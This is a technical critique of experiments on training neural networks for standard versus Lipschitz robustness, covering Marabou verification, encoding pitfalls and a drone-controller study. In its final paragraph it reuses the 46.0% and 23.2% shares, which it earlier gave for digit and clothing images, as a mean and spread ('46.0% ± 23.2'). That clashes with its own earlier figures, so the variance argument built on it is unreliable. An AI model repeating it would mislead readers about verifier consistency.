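A matched comparison would use δ = 1 for the SR network or L = 100 for the LR network. If SR training with δ = 1 also led to proofs of SR(0.1, 10) for nearly all images, the tighter limit would explain the result. If it led to proofs for far fewer images, the proportional limit in LR would explain part of the result. The tighter limit seems the more likely explanation, because searches often end at the edge of the ball, where the matched penalties are equal.

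Other results in the same paper also count against a general rule that stronger constraints train better. Training for strong classification robustness, which implies CR, improved CR much less than training for LR, which does not imply it. Adversarial training, which uses neither SR nor LR as a constraint, gave the best defence against SR attacks. The experiment better supports the more modest rule of training towards a tighter limit than the one to be proved.

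### Why Marabou proved LR for no image

One network satisfies SR for every image and LR for none, which is possible because SR(0.1, 10) is much weaker than LR(0.1, 10). Where the network is differentiable at the centre, LR(0.1, 10) requires the absolute gradients of each logit to add up to at most 10. That is an average of about 0.013 per pixel over 784 pixels, and about 0.004 over the 2,304 pixels of a traffic sign. If a logit is linear in the ball, SR(0.1, 10) allows its absolute gradients to add up to 100, so a network in which they add up to 30 would pass SR and fail LR at every image.

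Training with a Lipschitz penalty can easily produce a network whose average ratio of output distance to input distance is fairly close to the limit, but which still exceeds the limit on most pairs of inputs. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gives an example with networks that map images to vectors and classify them by comparing the vectors with stored prototypes. The training penalised ratios above 0.032. On handwritten digits, with a loss weight of 1, the average ratio was 0.049, about 1.5 times the limit, and 86.7% of the sampled pairs exceeded the limit.

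The share of images that pass is not very informative when it is 0. A table that tests only L = 10 gives 0% whether LR training reduced the smallest L that holds at each image from 200 to 11 or from 200 to 90. Reporting that smallest L for each image would be more useful.

The zeros might also come from the encoding, although this is only a hypothesis. A violation of LR requires an output change greater than Lt, but many linear programming tools use "at least" instead of "greater than". If the encoding used "at least", the centre would count as a violation, because the output change and the limit are both 0 there. Every network would then fail LR at every image, even a network whose output never changes. SR would be unaffected, because an output change of 0 is below 10.

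Rounding could have the same effect even with a strict inequality. If one program computes f(x̂) and the verifier computes a value that differs by 0.000001, the output seems to have changed at a distance of 0, where LR allows no change. Measuring from the label instead of f(x̂) would cause a larger error of this kind.

Three checks could test this hypothesis:

- Run the LR query on a network with all its weights set to 0. It satisfies LR for every L, so a reported violation would show that the encoding is wrong.
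- Look at how far the reported violations are from the centre. Distances of 0, or close to the rounding error, would point to the encoding.
- Require t to be at least 0.0001 and repeat the verification. This leaves out a tiny ball around the centre but still tests LR at all larger distances.

The attack results give some reason to try this. PGD found no violations of Lipschitz robustness (LR) for some images on the LR-trained clothing network, whereas Marabou proved LR for none. But this evidence is weak, because the attacked network had 100 hidden units and the verified one had 30, and because PGD can miss violations near the centre.

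Marabou may also have run out of time on some images. Casadio and colleagues say that none of their networks satisfied LR, but they also say that LR is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou. A share of 0% needs separate counts of violations and timeouts, because only a violation shows that the network fails the constraint.

### A drone controller

Kessler and colleagues used a verifier on a regression task. They trained small networks to imitate a conventional controller for a gliding drone, which the networks control by moving its centre of mass. One network was trained normally and another with the Lipschitz penalty described earlier. The researchers wanted to check LR around each training point but could not include the input distance in the formula, so they checked a version of SR instead.

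The variable t would have made the distance linear, so the obstacle seems to have been the tools rather than the mathematics. Marabou also did not support two calls to the same network in one query, so Kessler and colleagues built a double network that takes two inputs and returns both outputs. The double network is not strictly necessary when one input is a fixed training point, because that point's output can be computed in advance.

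The bigger problem is that their limit, L/ε, is 1/ε² times the matching value εL, which is one million times larger at ε = 0.001. Their limit also loosens as the ball shrinks, whereas an LR limit tightens.

They tested 16 combinations of radius and L. In ten of them, the limit L/ε was between 1 and 1,000, and both networks passed at every point checked. This is not surprising if the outputs were scaled from 0 to 1, as the inputs were, because they could then never change by more than 1. The table gives the other six combinations, along with the L that would match the limit tested.

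| Radius ε | L as reported | Limit tested, L/ε | Matching L | Ordinary training | Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 | Timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 10 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | Timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | Timed out | 0% |

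"Timed out" means the verifier did not finish checking 100 training points. Where both networks have a result, the one trained with the Lipschitz penalty did better by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points. Kessler and colleagues call this improvement marginal. They did not train a network with an SR penalty, so the study does not show whether SR or LR training works better.

For ordinary training, the reported share of points where the network stays within 0.1 is 96.1% for balls of radius 0.0001 and 98.5% for balls of radius 0.001. These figures cannot both be right for the same set of points. A network that stays within 0.1 throughout the larger ball also does so in the smaller one, so the share for the smaller ball should be at least as high. Perhaps timeouts left different points in the two calculations.

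The printed code also differs from SR. It subtracts the perturbed output from a stored output for the training point and checks only that the difference is not too large. Any increase in the output, however large, would therefore pass.

If the stored values come from the conventional controller rather than the network, the check also counts prediction errors as robustness failures. The figures are consistent with this. To exceed a limit of 0.1 within a distance of 0.0001, a network would need an average slope above 1,000, which seems implausible for such a small controller. Enlarging the radius a hundredfold lowers the share only from 99.7% to 92.5%. Repeating the check with a radius of 0 would show whether prediction errors are being counted, because a network cannot fail SR at the centre.

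Another property in the study requires the controller to pitch the drone down whenever it is far enough above its target line. The Lipschitz penalty reduced the distance at which the verifier could prove this from 46 to 30, but the corresponding distance below the line stayed at 42. Kessler and colleagues consider guarantees that hold only at such distances useless in practice.

A separate tool, CORA, calculates all the positions a controlled system can reach from a range of starting positions. It showed that the drone would be within a distance of 2 of the line after 20 seconds with the Lipschitz-trained controller, but not with the ordinary one. The two controllers may also have differed in how well they had learned the task, as the paper acknowledges, so robustness may not fully explain the result.

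### Later experiments

None of the later studies discussed here trains the same classifier with matched SR and LR constraints. The 2025 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues used SR for digits and LR for a drone controller, so they do not show which constraint works better.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* studies only a Lipschitz penalty. It measures violations on randomly chosen neighbours of the training points, and the paper notes that its robustness results are empirical and that its target L does not give a certified radius. Its finding that the constraint held more often for distant neighbours than for close ones, so that the penalty was often 0 for distant pairs, bears on the difference between SR and LR. One would expect this if output changes level off with distance, as they do in the ramp. In that case, checking only at the edge of a ball would make the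 network look less steep than it is.

In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues used Marabou to check digit and clothing classifiers for classification robustness rather than SR or LR. Marabou proved the property for 46.0% of digits and 23.2% of clothing images when the networks were trained with QLL. The best result with DL2 training was 10.4%, and ordinary training gave 0%.

Flinkow and colleagues report verification success rates of 46.0% ± 23.2 percentage points and 10.4% ± 21.6 percentage points, so networks trained in the same way can evidently differ a great deal in how often a verifier succeeds. Casadio and colleagues verified only one network for each training method and dataset. Their 73-point gap on traffic signs is probably too large to be chance, but chance is a more plausible explanation for the gap of about 34 points on clothing. A matched comparison of SR and LR would therefore need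 several networks for each constraint.
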